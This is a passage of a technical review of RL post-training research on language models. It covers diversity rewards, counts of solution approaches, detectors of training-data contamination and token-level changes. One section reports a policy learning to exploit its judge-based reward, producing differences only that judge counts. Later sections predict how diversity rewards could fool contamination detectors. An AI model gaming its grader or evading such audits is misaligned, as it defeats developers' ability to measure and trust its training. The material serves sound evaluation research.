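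One example from the 70B model suggests that some of the extra variety came from the reasons given for each answer. A user asks for a single website to buy a leather wallet and says that no reasoning is needed. The starting model replies "Amazon" four times. The Darling model names Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, with several clauses of justification each time, and the two Bellroy answers give different reasons. Li and colleagues count this as meaningful variation, but it can also make a repeated answer look new, and it ignores part of the request. The quality reward may also have encouraged the longer answers, so the bonus isn't necessarily the cause.

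Mathematics provides a test that doesn't depend on the classifier. Averaged over four competitions, pass@128 for Qwen3-4B was 50.2% before training, 53.4% after GRPO and 61.0% after Darling, so the extra variety helped the model solve more problems. DIVER and SetPO also improved on their baselines. Adding SetPO's bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 from 47.2% to 52.8% with GRPO and from 51.7% to 53.8% with DAPO. Li and colleagues offer an artificial task as evidence that the bonus preserved separate modes. The task had twelve options, four of them rewarded, and SetPO kept more of the options in use than GRPO did.

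Hu and colleagues also claim that DIVER's gains aren't merely superficial. As evidence, they report that a language model ranked DIVER's solutions first in 76.4% of cases. It judged them on completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency, none of which concerns variety.

### Counting approaches

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, set out to count strategies directly. By their definition, two correct solutions to a problem follow different approaches if they diverge meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

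- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry;
- the structures that frame the problem, such as an auxiliary function or direct substitution;
- the viewpoint, such as coordinate or synthetic geometry.

One of their problems asks for the length of an angle bisector in a triangle with sides 9, 12 and 15. All six correct solutions they print first use the angle bisector theorem to divide the opposite side into 5 and 4. Four then use a ready-made formula for the bisector's length, one uses Stewart's theorem and one uses the law of cosines. The solutions share much of their text and differ in approach only in the last part.

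To obtain human labels, Lee and colleagues chose 80 pairs of solutions to 20 problems from the MATH dataset, balanced so that about half the pairs shared an approach. Two annotators from a pool of 17 with engineering-related degrees judged each pair. The two agreed on 80% of pairs overall, but agreement was 91% for intermediate algebra and only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability. Random guessing would produce agreement about half the time, so the labels in those last two areas are fairly noisy.

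Lee and colleagues resolved the disagreements themselves and then tested GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, as a judge. It matched the final labels on 85% of pairs. It was wrong on only two of the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed, so it must have matched the resolved label on just 6 of the 16 disputed pairs. The judge is reliable when the distinction is clear, but borderline counts depend on its threshold, and it is instructed to merge doubtful cases.

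Existing diversity measures did worse than the judge. On a typical problem, about 61% of the words in a correct solution also appeared in other correct solutions, and both word overlap and embedding distance became less informative when the overlap was high. Light rewording, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, was enough to make the measures rate two solutions with the same approach as more different than two with different approaches. The measures could usually distinguish sets with one approach from sets with two, but they were much weaker at distinguishing two from three. A diversity reward needs to detect that kind of difference once a group contains some variety.

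### Approach coverage after training

Approach coverage is the expected number of distinct approaches among a fixed number of correct answers, here 16. Lee and colleagues drew 64 samples per problem, had the judge cluster the correct ones, and estimated coverage with the same kind of subset formula as pass@k. If M correct answers include n that use a given approach, the chance that 16 of them contain it is

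1 − C(M − n, 16) / C(M, 16)

and coverage is the sum of these chances over all approaches. In the three-route example, coverage is about 2.4 for the base model. It is about 1.8 after ordinary reward training has raised the success rate to 90%, and almost 3 for an even split. Because coverage looks only at correct answers, a rise in accuracy doesn't increase it automatically.

The measure makes sense only for problems with several possible approaches. GPT-5.2 proposed four approaches to each problem, and a small Qwen model tried to solve the problem with each one. Lee and colleagues kept problems where at least three distinct approaches worked, about a third of the 7,500 in the MATH training set. They measured coverage on at most 150 of these, and required at least 16 correct answers for each from every version of the 3-billion-parameter model, including the base model. The results therefore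 apply to problems that a small model could already solve about a quarter of the time.

They trained Qwen2.5 base models for 100 steps on MATH. Pass@1 and pass@32 below are percentages on OlympiadBench, a harder set of problems:

| Training | 3B pass@1 | 3B pass@32 | 3B coverage | 7B pass@1 | 7B pass@32 | 7B coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2 | 60.3 | 2.302 | 19.1 | 66.5 | 1.956 |
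| GRPO | 27.8 | 64.4 | 1.786 | 37.1 | 71.7 | 1.761 |
| DQO | 26.5 | 63.9 | 1.853 | 31.9 | 66.2 | 1.508 |
| DIVER, textual | 28.2 | 65.9 | 1.519 | 38.4 | 72.2 | 1.524 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3 | 66.7 | 1.884 | 39.4 | 71.1 | 1.573 |

At 3 billion parameters, every trained model beats the base model at pass@32 but covers fewer approaches. A tester looking for a crossover within 32 attempts would find none, even though counting approaches would show a clear decline. A model can therefore pass one test and fail the other, but the two measures come from different problems, so this doesn't prove that coverage and pass@32 moved in opposite directions on the same problem.

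At 7 billion parameters, all three diversity methods have lower coverage than plain GRPO. DQO also loses more than five points of pass@1, and its pass@32 is slightly below the base model's.

The drop from the base model is much better established than the ranking of the methods. When Lee and colleagues retrained the 3B models with three random seeds, average coverage was 1.71 for GRPO, 1.69 for DQO, 1.61 for textual DIVER and 1.75 for equation DIVER. The standard deviations were between 0.09 and 0.14, so the methods overlap, but the base model is four to seven standard deviations higher. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as a second judge, coverage was between 1.71 and 1.79 for the four trained models and 2.13 for the base model. Textual DIVER's low figure of 1.519 rose to 1.756 under this judge, close to GRPO's 1.791. These results support the view that the diversity rewards failed to preserve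 approaches. It remains uncertain whether they made the loss worse, as the 7B figures suggest.

Longer training didn't help. After 200 steps, coverage for the 3B model was 1.45 with GRPO, 1.45 with textual DIVER and 1.59 with DQO. DQO's accuracy had barely improved since step 100.

Coverage may also have fallen further on these problems than it would on unfamiliar ones, because they come from the same MATH training set as the prompts used for reinforcement learning. If those prompts included these problems, part of the decline could come from training on them rather than from the method in general.

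The lost approaches had practical value. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned 3B Qwen model for 16 solutions that followed either one approach or four. Majority voting over the 16 gave the right answer 58.1% of the time with one approach and 64.9% with four.

### Where the extra textual variety went

DIVER did raise its own measures in these runs. To find out how, Lee and colleagues split textual diversity into pairs of solutions with the same approach and pairs with different approaches:

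textual diversity = α · (average distance within approaches) + (1 − α) · (average distance between approaches)

Here α is the share of solution pairs that use the same approach. Diversity can rise because same-approach solutions become less alike, because different-approach solutions become less alike, or because fewer pairs share an approach. Between training steps 25 and 100, 80.6% of the gain came from same-approach solutions becoming less alike.

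The 80.6% figure rules out a shift towards more approaches as the source of most of the gain. Together with the fall in coverage, that is enough to support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the model was finding new ways to write up a shrinking set of methods. The figure doesn't show that training singled out same-approach solutions for rewording, because if 80% of pairs share an approach and all distances grow by the same amount, 80% of the gain will fall within approaches anyway.

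The equation measure gives more specific evidence. Lee and colleagues compared sets of four solutions that all used the same approach with sets split evenly between two approaches. During training with the equation bonus, equation diversity rose sharply in the single-approach sets but stayed fairly constant in the mixed ones. Expanding all distances evenly wouldn't produce this pattern.

### Rewarding approaches directly

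If surface measures are the problem, an obvious remedy is to put the judge into the reward. Lee and colleagues did this with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, because calling GPT-5.2 throughout training would have been too expensive. For each prompt, the Qwen judge grouped the correct responses by approach, and each response in a group of n received a diversity score of 1/√n, so the group contributed √n in total. Seven responses using one approach and one using another would score 3.65 in total, while four of each would score 4. Lee and colleagues also tried a smoothed version and a steeper score of 1/n, which most resembles Darling.

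They measured coverage with the Qwen judge that had supplied the reward and with GPT-5.2, which had played no part in training. The percentages below compare each model with the base model:

| 3B model | Qwen judge (in training) | Change | GPT judge (held out) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.031 | – | 2.302 | – |
| GRPO | 1.702 | −16% | 1.786 | −22% |
| Score 1/√n | 1.657 | −18% | 1.426 | −38% |
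| Smoothed score | 1.786 | −12% | 1.499 | −35% |
| Score 1/n | 1.708 | −16% | 1.492 | −35% |

With the 1/√n score, coverage fell by 18% according to the Qwen judge used in training and by 38% according to the held-out GPT judge. The GPT judge counted more approaches than the Qwen judge in the base and GRPO models, but fewer in all three models trained on the Qwen judge's decisions. This reversal happened within the first few training steps. Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to produce differences that only the Qwen judge counts as new approaches.

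That explanation fits the reversal, but the policy wasn't very good at exploiting its judge. Even by the Qwen judge's count, the reward mostly failed to increase diversity. Two of the three models are not meaningfully more diverse than GRPO, and one is slightly less diverse. The evidence of exploitation is the extra loss under the GPT judge, which appears with all three scoring rules and is larger than the usual variation between GRPO seeds. With only one model size, it's too early to say that every judge-based reward would fail this way. A stronger judge or a panel of different judges might be harder to exploit.

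### Emotional arcs and story openings

Fiction has no correct answer against which to count strategies, but it shows a similar gap between surface and structure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper for an ICML 2026 workshop, reports that variety in stories' emotional arcs and types of opening collapsed even when training used techniques meant to preserve diversity. A preliminary diagnosis is that training exploits and amplifies implicit preferences in the reward. For example, if a reward model gives slightly higher scores to stories that end in reconciliation, a diversity bonus based on embeddings could vary the characters and settings while every story still ends that way.

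The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it adds to the mathematical results mainly by suggesting that the problem extends beyond mathematics. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) makes the related criticism that measures based on repeated words and embedding distance don't specify which properties of a story are worth preserving. It proposes tracking theme, emotion and style separately.

Another possible remedy is to widen the model's range before any reward training. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) proposes continued pretraining on varied creative texts, followed by reinforcement learning with a diversity reward. This makes sense in principle, but it would make the marks of reward optimisation harder to detect, because comparing the final model with the original base model would mix the effects of both stages.

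### A candidate signature

These results suggest two signs a tester could look for. A model trained with a surface-level diversity reward should vary its wording or equations a great deal while using few approaches. Its diversity should also have fallen less on the measure used in training than on a comparable measure that wasn't used. In the judge experiment, the two judges' estimates of the decline differ by 6 percentage points for GRPO and by 19 to 23 points for the models trained on a judge. A tester who didn't know which measure the developer had used could apply several and look for an outlier.

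Counting a model's approaches requires only sampled text and a judge, but both parts of the signature are changes, so they are clearest when measured against a reference model. The absolute numbers are hard to interpret without one. For example, the 7B base model's coverage of 1.956 is closer to the 3B GRPO model's 1.786 than to the 3B base model's 2.302.

Training without a diversity reward can also produce answers that vary in wording but little in meaning. In the Llama-3.3-70B experiment above, plain GRPO reduced the number of different answers while raising the share of distinct four-word sequences. The Olmo 3 results from Karouzos and colleagues show the same pattern. A higher sampling temperature could also add variation in wording. The equation result is more distinctive, because ordinary training is less likely to produce new formulas within a single approach as a by-product. But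 Lee and colleagues observed it during training with one method and did not compare it across methods.

Disagreement between judges should be harder to produce by accident, but the evidence for it comes from only three training runs of one 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Two judges can also disagree for ordinary reasons, such as using different thresholds for counting approaches as distinct. The comparison with GRPO controls for this only if the difference in thresholds has the same effect on both models' writing styles.

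It is also unclear how far the results extend to larger models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four frontier models for as many strategies as possible on 80 competition problems. Human solvers had produced 217 families of strategies for these problems. The models each found between 110 and 184 valid ones, although all four scored at least 95% when asked for a single solution. On a subset of 20 problems, even the best model recovered only 39 of the 55 human strategies after three runs. So large models, too, can be highly accurate yet limited in the range of strategies they find. But the human list pools the work of many people, and the study did not compare the models with base models or alternative training methods, so it cannot show what caused the shortfall.

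None of these studies has tested the signature as a classifier. Such a test would require many models trained with and without diversity rewards, including some trained by imitation, and a count of how often the signature identified them correctly. GRPO overlapped with the diversity methods in the seed experiment, which suggests that approach coverage alone would separate them poorly. A textual bonus might also affect detectors that use the edit distance between answers to identify training prompts, since it rewards the differences in wording that these detectors measure.

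## Similarity among repeated answers to one prompt

When a model has trained on a prompt many times, its answers to that prompt tend to resemble one another more than its answers to other prompts do. Some detectors use this similarity to identify training data. One, Min-kNN Distance, needs only black-box access and works moderately well after ordinary reward training, including training that encourages exploration. No study of these detectors includes a model trained with a pass@k, reward-proportional or diversity reward, so we can only predict how those methods would affect this similarity.

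### Min-kNN Distance

Zhang and colleagues score each prompt in four steps:

1. Sample 32 answers at a temperature of 0.7, stopping each one at 1,024 tokens.
2. For every pair of answers, count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, and divide by the length of the longer answer.
3. For each answer, keep only the distance to its nearest neighbour.
4. Average the ten smallest of these 32 distances.

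A low score suggests that the prompt was in the training set.

Suppose each prompt has four answers of ten words each, and the score is the average of the two smallest nearest-neighbour distances. On one prompt, answers 1 and 2 differ in one word, answers 3 and 4 differ in two, and every other pair differs in seven. The nearest-neighbour distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, so the score is 0.1. On another prompt, every pair differs in five words, so the score is 0.5. The average distance over all pairs would not show this difference, because it is 0.52 for the first prompt and 0.50 for the second.

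Nearest neighbours work better here because reward training usually leaves a few clusters of similar answers rather than one fixed answer. The score also ignores up to 22 of the 32 answers, so a prompt can look familiar even if most of the model's answers to it differ.

### Self-Critique

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, introduce Self-Critique, a method that compares patterns of uncertainty instead of wording. The model first answers a problem, choosing the most probable token at each step. The tester then shows the model this answer and asks for a different line of reasoning. The tester records the entropy at every token of both answers. If the two entropy sequences are similar, the model has probably stayed on its original path, which suggests that it trained on the problem.

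The score is the cosine similarity of the two sequences, with zeros added to the end of the shorter one, multiplied by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. If the entropies are (0, 1, 0, 0) for the first answer and (0, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) for the second, the cosine similarity is 0.8 and the length ratio is 4/5, so the score is 0.64. The comparison depends on position. If the second answer were the first with one fully predictable word added at the start, its entropies would be (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and the score would be zero. Real sequences are longer and less sparse, so the effect would be milder, but small shifts in the text could still add noise.

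The method needs token probabilities, which many providers don't release, although Tao and colleagues call it black-box. Probabilities for a few tokens are enough. On AIME 2025 problems, the AUC was 0.70 with entropy computed from the three most probable tokens and 0.72 with fifty.

### How the answers converge

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model once with GRPO and once with DAPO, each for 200 steps, or about six passes through the data. At each checkpoint they sampled 32 answers to each of 300 training prompts and measured variety of wording, variety of meaning, and how often one answer entailed or contradicted another. Variety fell steadily on all three measures under both algorithms, even though DAPO uses clip-higher to encourage exploration.

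Much of the convergence was in the mathematics itself. Three-word fragments that recurred in at least half the answers included restatements of the problem and stock phrases such as "let's denote the", but fragments of algebra and logic increased fastest. Reasoning structures also varied less on training prompts than on unseen ones. About 45% of training prompts had at most two clusters of reasoning, compared with 22% of unseen prompts. Each group had only about 50 prompts, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

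### How well the detectors work

Zhang and colleagues tested the detectors on four openly released models and four that they trained themselves. For each open model, they compared 300 problems from its training data with 300 from other sources. They trained their own models on either Knights and Knaves puzzles, where each character always lies or always tells the truth, or satisfiability (SAT) puzzles, which ask for values that meet a list of logical conditions. Each test of these models used 100 puzzles, half of them from training.

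The table gives AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing. Perplexity is a standard measure of how improbable a model finds a text, and low perplexity counts here as evidence of training. The last column has the figures that Tao and colleagues obtained for Self-Critique on the same kinds of model and puzzle:

| Model and data | Min-kNN | Perplexity | Self-Critique | Self-Critique (Tao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
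| SimpleRL-32B | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.49 | – |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.48 | – |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.58 | – |
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.51 | – |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, Knights and Knaves | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Knights and Knaves | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, SAT | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SAT | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

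Min-kNN Distance averages 0.70 and has the best score in every row of Zhang and colleagues' comparison. More samples and higher temperatures improved its score, but the method takes about 6.7 seconds per prompt, compared with 2.2 for Self-Critique.

An AUC of 0.70 isn't enough to accuse a developer of training on one particular problem. If the scores of seen and unseen prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen prompts would catch only about 18% of seen ones. Training on a whole benchmark is easier to detect. Under the same assumption, and if the scores were independent, the average over 30 seen prompts would be lower than the average over 30 unseen ones more than 99% of the time. But this comparison works only if the two sets would have had similar scores without training.

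Self-Critique averages 0.51 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, while Tao and colleagues report averages of 0.70 and 0.64 for the two models in the last four rows, including tests on AIME problems. They also report 0.74 for a mathematical Qwen model and 0.62 for a Llama model. Chance differences between small test sets probably don't explain the whole disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues' results on the SAT puzzles fall below both of Tao and colleagues' 95% intervals (0.56 to 0.76 for Qwen and 0.55 to 0.77 for DeepSeek). One possible cause is the 1,024-token limit. If both answers hit it, their length ratio is always 1 and that part of the score adds no information. Another is that the two groups trained their models separately.

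A third group, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), got mixed results in *LaRA*. They tested Self-Critique on three other open models, with 30 seen and 30 unseen problems for each, and got AUCs of 0.70, 0.44 and 0.42. When they continued training the model that had scored 0.70, the AUC went to 0.58 and then 0.78. Their own detector, which needs access to the weights because it examines the model's internal activations, scored 0.63, 0.80 and 0.54. On the third model, a version of Olmo trained by reinforcement learning directly from its base model, none of the individual detectors they tried exceeded 0.54. Self-Critique may measure a real mark, but it isn't yet a dependable detector.

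### Seen problems may simply be easier

For the open models, the training problems and the unseen problems come from different sources. The unseen set has 260 problems from AIME, BeyondAIME and Omni-MATH, mostly difficult competition problems, and 40 from MATH-500. If these are harder than the training problems, a model will fail on them more often and in more ways, so its answers would vary more even if training had no effect specific to the prompts it used.

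The perplexity scores suggest that differences between the problem sources may account for part of the performance on the open models. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, found that training on particular problems with RLVR can change a model's behaviour on them without a matching increase in likelihood-based signals, so we would expect perplexity to do poorly. It averages 0.53 on the logic puzzles, as expected, but 0.67 on the open models. Min-kNN Distance leads it by 0.15 on the puzzles and by only 0.05 on the open models. However, the open models also had different and often longer training, which could also explain the difference.

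The puzzle results deserve more weight because the seen and unseen puzzles came from the same generators. Min-kNN Distance averages 0.68 on these puzzles, slightly below its 0.72 average on the open models. With 50 puzzles in each group, the sampling error is roughly 0.05, so 0.80 and the two scores of 0.68 are clearly above chance, but 0.57 might not be. This is decent evidence that training on the prompts has a real effect, though only for two models of one size.

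Rewording the prompts doesn't show whether the detector partly measures difficulty, because a reworded problem is usually about as hard as the original. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reword the 300 training prompts for DAPO-Qwen-32B, the AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. They take this as evidence that the detector responds to learned reasoning and not to the wording of the prompt, but a detector that partly measured difficulty would also give a similar AUC. A better check would be to run the detector on each model as it was before reinforcement learning. An AUC near 0.5 there would rule out an existing difference between the two sets of problems.

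Some of the supposedly unseen problems may also have been in the training data. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, audited sixteen open RLVR collections, including DAPO's, for overlap with benchmarks such as MATH-500 and AIME. Exact text matching found only about 7% of the confirmed overlaps in her held-out sample, but her most reliable rule flagged only 1,314 of nearly 1.7 million training items. Such overlap would make a detector look worse than it is. If a tenth of the supposedly unseen problems were training problems, a true AUC of 0.75 would be measured as about 0.73.

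### Which prompts are detectable

Training leaves a strong mark only where it changes what the model does. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew seen and unseen prompts from the same split of the MATH dataset to avoid differences in source. Their detector, DIBA, compares a trained model's success rate and token probabilities with those of the model before reinforcement learning. Its AUC was between 0.77 and 0.94 on prompts where the success rate was not stuck at zero or one, but between 0.49 and 0.55 on prompts that the model always solved both before and after training.

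DIBA doesn't measure similarity directly, so these figures don't carry over to Min-kNN Distance. But the pattern fits how GRPO works, because the model learns nothing from a prompt once all the sampled answers are correct. A similar effect may explain Tao and colleagues' result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems already in many models' pretraining data. Self-Critique had an AUC of only 0.59 over the whole test set, but 0.88 on the tenth of problems with the weakest signs of pretraining exposure. Zhang and colleagues saw the same trend with Min-kNN Distance. A developer's training data may therefore be hardest to detect where the starting model could already answer the problems correctly.

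### Imitation can leave the same mark

A positive result from Min-kNN Distance doesn't show that the developer used reinforcement learning. The clearest evidence comes from OpenR1-Distill-7B, which learned by imitating the reasoning of a reward-trained teacher. When Zhang and colleagues compared 300 prompts from its distillation data with 300 held-out problems, Min-kNN Distance reached an AUC of 0.76, as high as the best result on the open RLVR models. Perplexity reached 0.70 and Self-Critique 0.65.

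Zhang and colleagues suggest that the student partly inherited the teacher's narrow reasoning. Imitation might also narrow the student's answers however the teacher was trained, and the two sets of problems may differ in difficulty. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Self-Critique isn't specific to reinforcement learning either. Tao and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.62 on a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse responses. They obtained the same AUC on a model trained on the same data with PPO, which learns from responses the model generates during training.

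### Methods that keep entropy up

Existing tests cover a few methods that aim to preserve exploration, and none removed the mark. Min-kNN Distance scored 0.72 on DAPO-Qwen-32B. When Tao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Knights and Knaves, Self-Critique scored 0.61 after both PPO and GRPO, and 0.60 after DAPO. Liu and colleagues found that training prompts were easier to detect after DAPO than after GRPO, even though DAPO encourages exploration, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.84 compared with 0.71 to 0.75. They suggest that the model learns more effectively with DAPO and so moves further from its starting point.

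KL penalties gave little protection either. Liu and colleagues found that strengthening the penalty usually had only a small effect on DIBA. The main exception was a run in which the penalty was so strong that the training reward stayed near the starting model's level. Min-kNN Distance also detected training prompts in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ProRL, which uses a KL penalty, scoring 0.80 for mathematics and 0.69 for code. The mathematics figure may be inflated because the unseen problems all came from BeyondAIME, which is especially difficult. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower figure for code to the greater variety of possible programs.

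### Predictions for the other methods

The predictions that follow are inferences from how each method works.

Higher accuracy can make answers more alike even if a method preserves the proportions of the correct routes. In the three-route example, two answers from the base model take the same correct route 4% of the time, mostly because 74% of its answers are wrong. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the base proportions, that share rises to 63%. After ordinary reward training to 90% success, it is 71%. So if the wrong answers differ from one another, most of the increase in similarity comes from higher accuracy, and only a little from the drift towards route A.

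With an even split over A, B and C, two answers share a route 33% of the time, but Min-kNN Distance depends only on close neighbours. About 11 of 32 answers would take each route, so nearly every answer would have several others on its route. If the model writes up each route in a fixed way, the score will still be low. Preserving a handful of strategies is therefore not enough to hide a training prompt from this detector, and the wording within each strategy has to vary too.

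We expect pass@k training to weaken detection on easy prompts and perhaps improve it on hard ones, with no clear prediction for the average. With eight samples and k = 4, updates on a prompt stop once five answers are correct, so answers to easy training prompts should become less rigid than under pass@1 training. Detection could still succeed on these prompts, because about 20 of 32 answers would be correct at that success rate and the detector needs only ten with close neighbours. Pass@k training also puts more weight on hard prompts, where it may produce larger changes. A second stage of pass@1 training on the same prompts would probably restore much of the lost signal.

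Reward-proportional sampling has the strongest theoretical case for reducing similarity within a route. If the target includes the reference model as a prior and has no length normalisation, all correct answers keep their relative probabilities, including different ways of writing up the same route. Training would then not make the wording of correct answers less varied, although answers would still become more alike as more of them were correct. FlowRL's loss enforces these proportions only weakly, and short runs can miss the target, so we expect a smaller reduction in practice. Even if the method fully succeeded, DIBA might still identify the training prompts, because it can use the improvement in accuracy directly.

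A reward for textual diversity is the kind most likely to defeat Min-kNN Distance, because rewording an answer usually raises both DIVER's textual bonus and the edit distance. Lee and colleagues found that most of the added variety came from rewording within the same approach, which makes this more plausible because answers that share an approach are the most likely to be nearest neighbours. The bonus acts only on training prompts, so answers to those prompts could become more varied than answers to unseen ones. The AUC would then fall below 0.5, and a tester who suspected this could reverse the sign of the score. If the added variety carried over equally to unseen prompts, the AUC might still be above 0.5.

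Rewards based on equations, embeddings or a judge should affect the detector less directly. An equation bonus might break up the repeated algebraic fragments but leave the surrounding prose unchanged. A judge that ignores wording would give the model no reason to vary it. A tester could replace edit distance with a count of solution approaches and compare seen with unseen prompts. This count would ignore rewording, but the test would work only if training had narrowed the approaches more on the seen prompts. Lee and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

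## Where in a response the changes fall

Comparing finished answers can show that they have become more alike, but not which token choices caused this. A tester who has token probabilities for both the trained model and its reference can compare them at each token. After ordinary reward training, the probabilities are close at most tokens and differ sharply at a few, with the largest average differences near the start of a response. Clip-higher spreads the differences over more tokens but doesn't remove this pattern. The likely effects of the other diversity-preserving methods are mostly inferred.

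### Two models on one text

To compare two models token by token, we give both the same text and record the probabilities each assigns to the next token at every position. We measure the difference between the two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is their mean KL divergence from their average. It is zero when the distributions are identical and can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69.

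Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, discuss a school problem that makes a good example. Henry means to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 more than he meant to, drops 5 and has 110 left. We can work backwards (110 + 5 = 115, 115 − 15 = 100, and half of that is 50), or call last year's number x and solve an equation. The probabilities in this table are invented:

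| Text so far | Next token | Base model | Trained model | Base entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry has 110 cookies left. | Before / Let / Since | 0.50 / 0.40 / 0.10 | 0.08 / 0.90 / 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Let x be the number of cook | ies / other | 0.999 / 0.001 | 0.999 / 0.001 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 110 + 5 = 11 | 5 / 6 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The first row shows a forking token, where "Before" leads to working backwards and "Let" leads to the equation. Training has made one of the two almost certain. The token in the second row only completes a word. In the third row, training has made an arithmetic slip less likely.

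A real experiment gave a result similar to the first row. Zhou and Li sampled 64 answers to this problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model and 64 from its reward-trained version. The base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct answers, and the trained model never did.

The comparison requires both models' probabilities on a text the tester supplies, so an interface that returns probabilities only for the model's own output isn't enough.

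### Training on the uncertain tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, identified forking tokens by entropy alone. Of over a million tokens of reasoning they collected from Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, about half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% exceeded 0.672, roughly the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since", while word endings and pieces of formulas had the lowest. Raising the sampling temperature only at the high-entropy tokens gave much better accuracy than raising it only at the others, and lowering it only at the high-entropy tokens hurt accuracy more than lowering it only at the others.

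Wang and colleagues treat all of the top 20% of tokens by entropy as forking tokens. A response of 10,000 tokens would contain about 2,000 forks, far more than the times a model could plausibly change its method. Many of these tokens must be choices of wording, so high entropy is at best a rough guide to where the model chooses its strategy.

They then trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with DAPO and compared which token positions had the highest entropy before and after training. Of the top 20% of positions, 86.7% were the same in both models, compared with 20% by chance. Entropy rose most where it was already high and changed little elsewhere. DAPO's clip-higher rule probably caused the rise.

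To find out which tokens matter for learning, they discarded the updates from the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy. Accuracy is in percent, and the average covers six mathematics benchmarks:

| Base model | Average, all tokens | Average, top 20% | AIME 2024 gain | AIME 2025 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | +5.2 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | +7.7 | +11.0 |

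Ignoring 80% of the tokens during training did not harm the 8B model and helped the larger models. Training the 8B model on only those tokens substantially reduced its performance. The evidence outside the Qwen family is weak. Llama-3.1-8B had to be trained to imitate 10,000 answers from a Qwen model before DAPO would work at all, and Wang and colleagues find the Llama result less convincing because both versions scored poorly on AIME.

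The experiment shows which tokens provide the useful training signal, but the model's behaviour may change at other tokens, because updates at forking tokens alter weights that the model uses for every token.

### How many tokens change

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, took AIME solutions written by two reward-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B and computed the divergence from the base model at every token. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO version, and at more than 98% for SimpleRL, which was trained with GRPO. On average, the divergence was highest at the beginning of a response, lower in the middle and slightly higher again at the end, where the model formats its answer, but individual responses varied a great deal.

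These figures come from distributions cut off at a top-p of 0.7, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of about 0.7. In the cookie example, both models give the correct digit in the third row a probability above 0.7, so their cut-off distributions would be identical even though the slip has become ten times rarer. The cut-off can hide this kind of improvement, but it doesn't explain the main result, because Meng and colleagues found similar sparsity with estimates of the full distributions.

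At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. The base model assigned a probability below 0.01 to only about 5% of DAPO's most probable tokens at these positions.

Meng and colleagues' results partly contradict the idea that RLVR acts mainly on uncertain tokens. SimpleRL's changes were concentrated at such tokens, but DAPO also overturned choices to which the base model had given high probability. The two groups measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. If training swaps two probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy stays the same, but the divergence is 0.49. Both groups include researchers at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models they studied, so neither is independent of the developer.

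To test whether the few changed tokens account for the gain in accuracy, Meng and colleagues let one model write and replaced its token with a sample from the other wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. They limited the number of replacements and increased the limit until accuracy reached the other model's level. For AIME 2024, the counts below exclude replacements that happened to produce the same token:

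| Model writing | Source of replacements | Tokens replaced per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Replacing tokens wherever the models differ noticeably brings the mixture close to the model that supplies the replacements, by construction, so it isn't surprising that accuracy transfers. It is more informative that so few replacements were needed. The base model couldn't have made the improvement alone, because choosing the positions required the trained model's probabilities.

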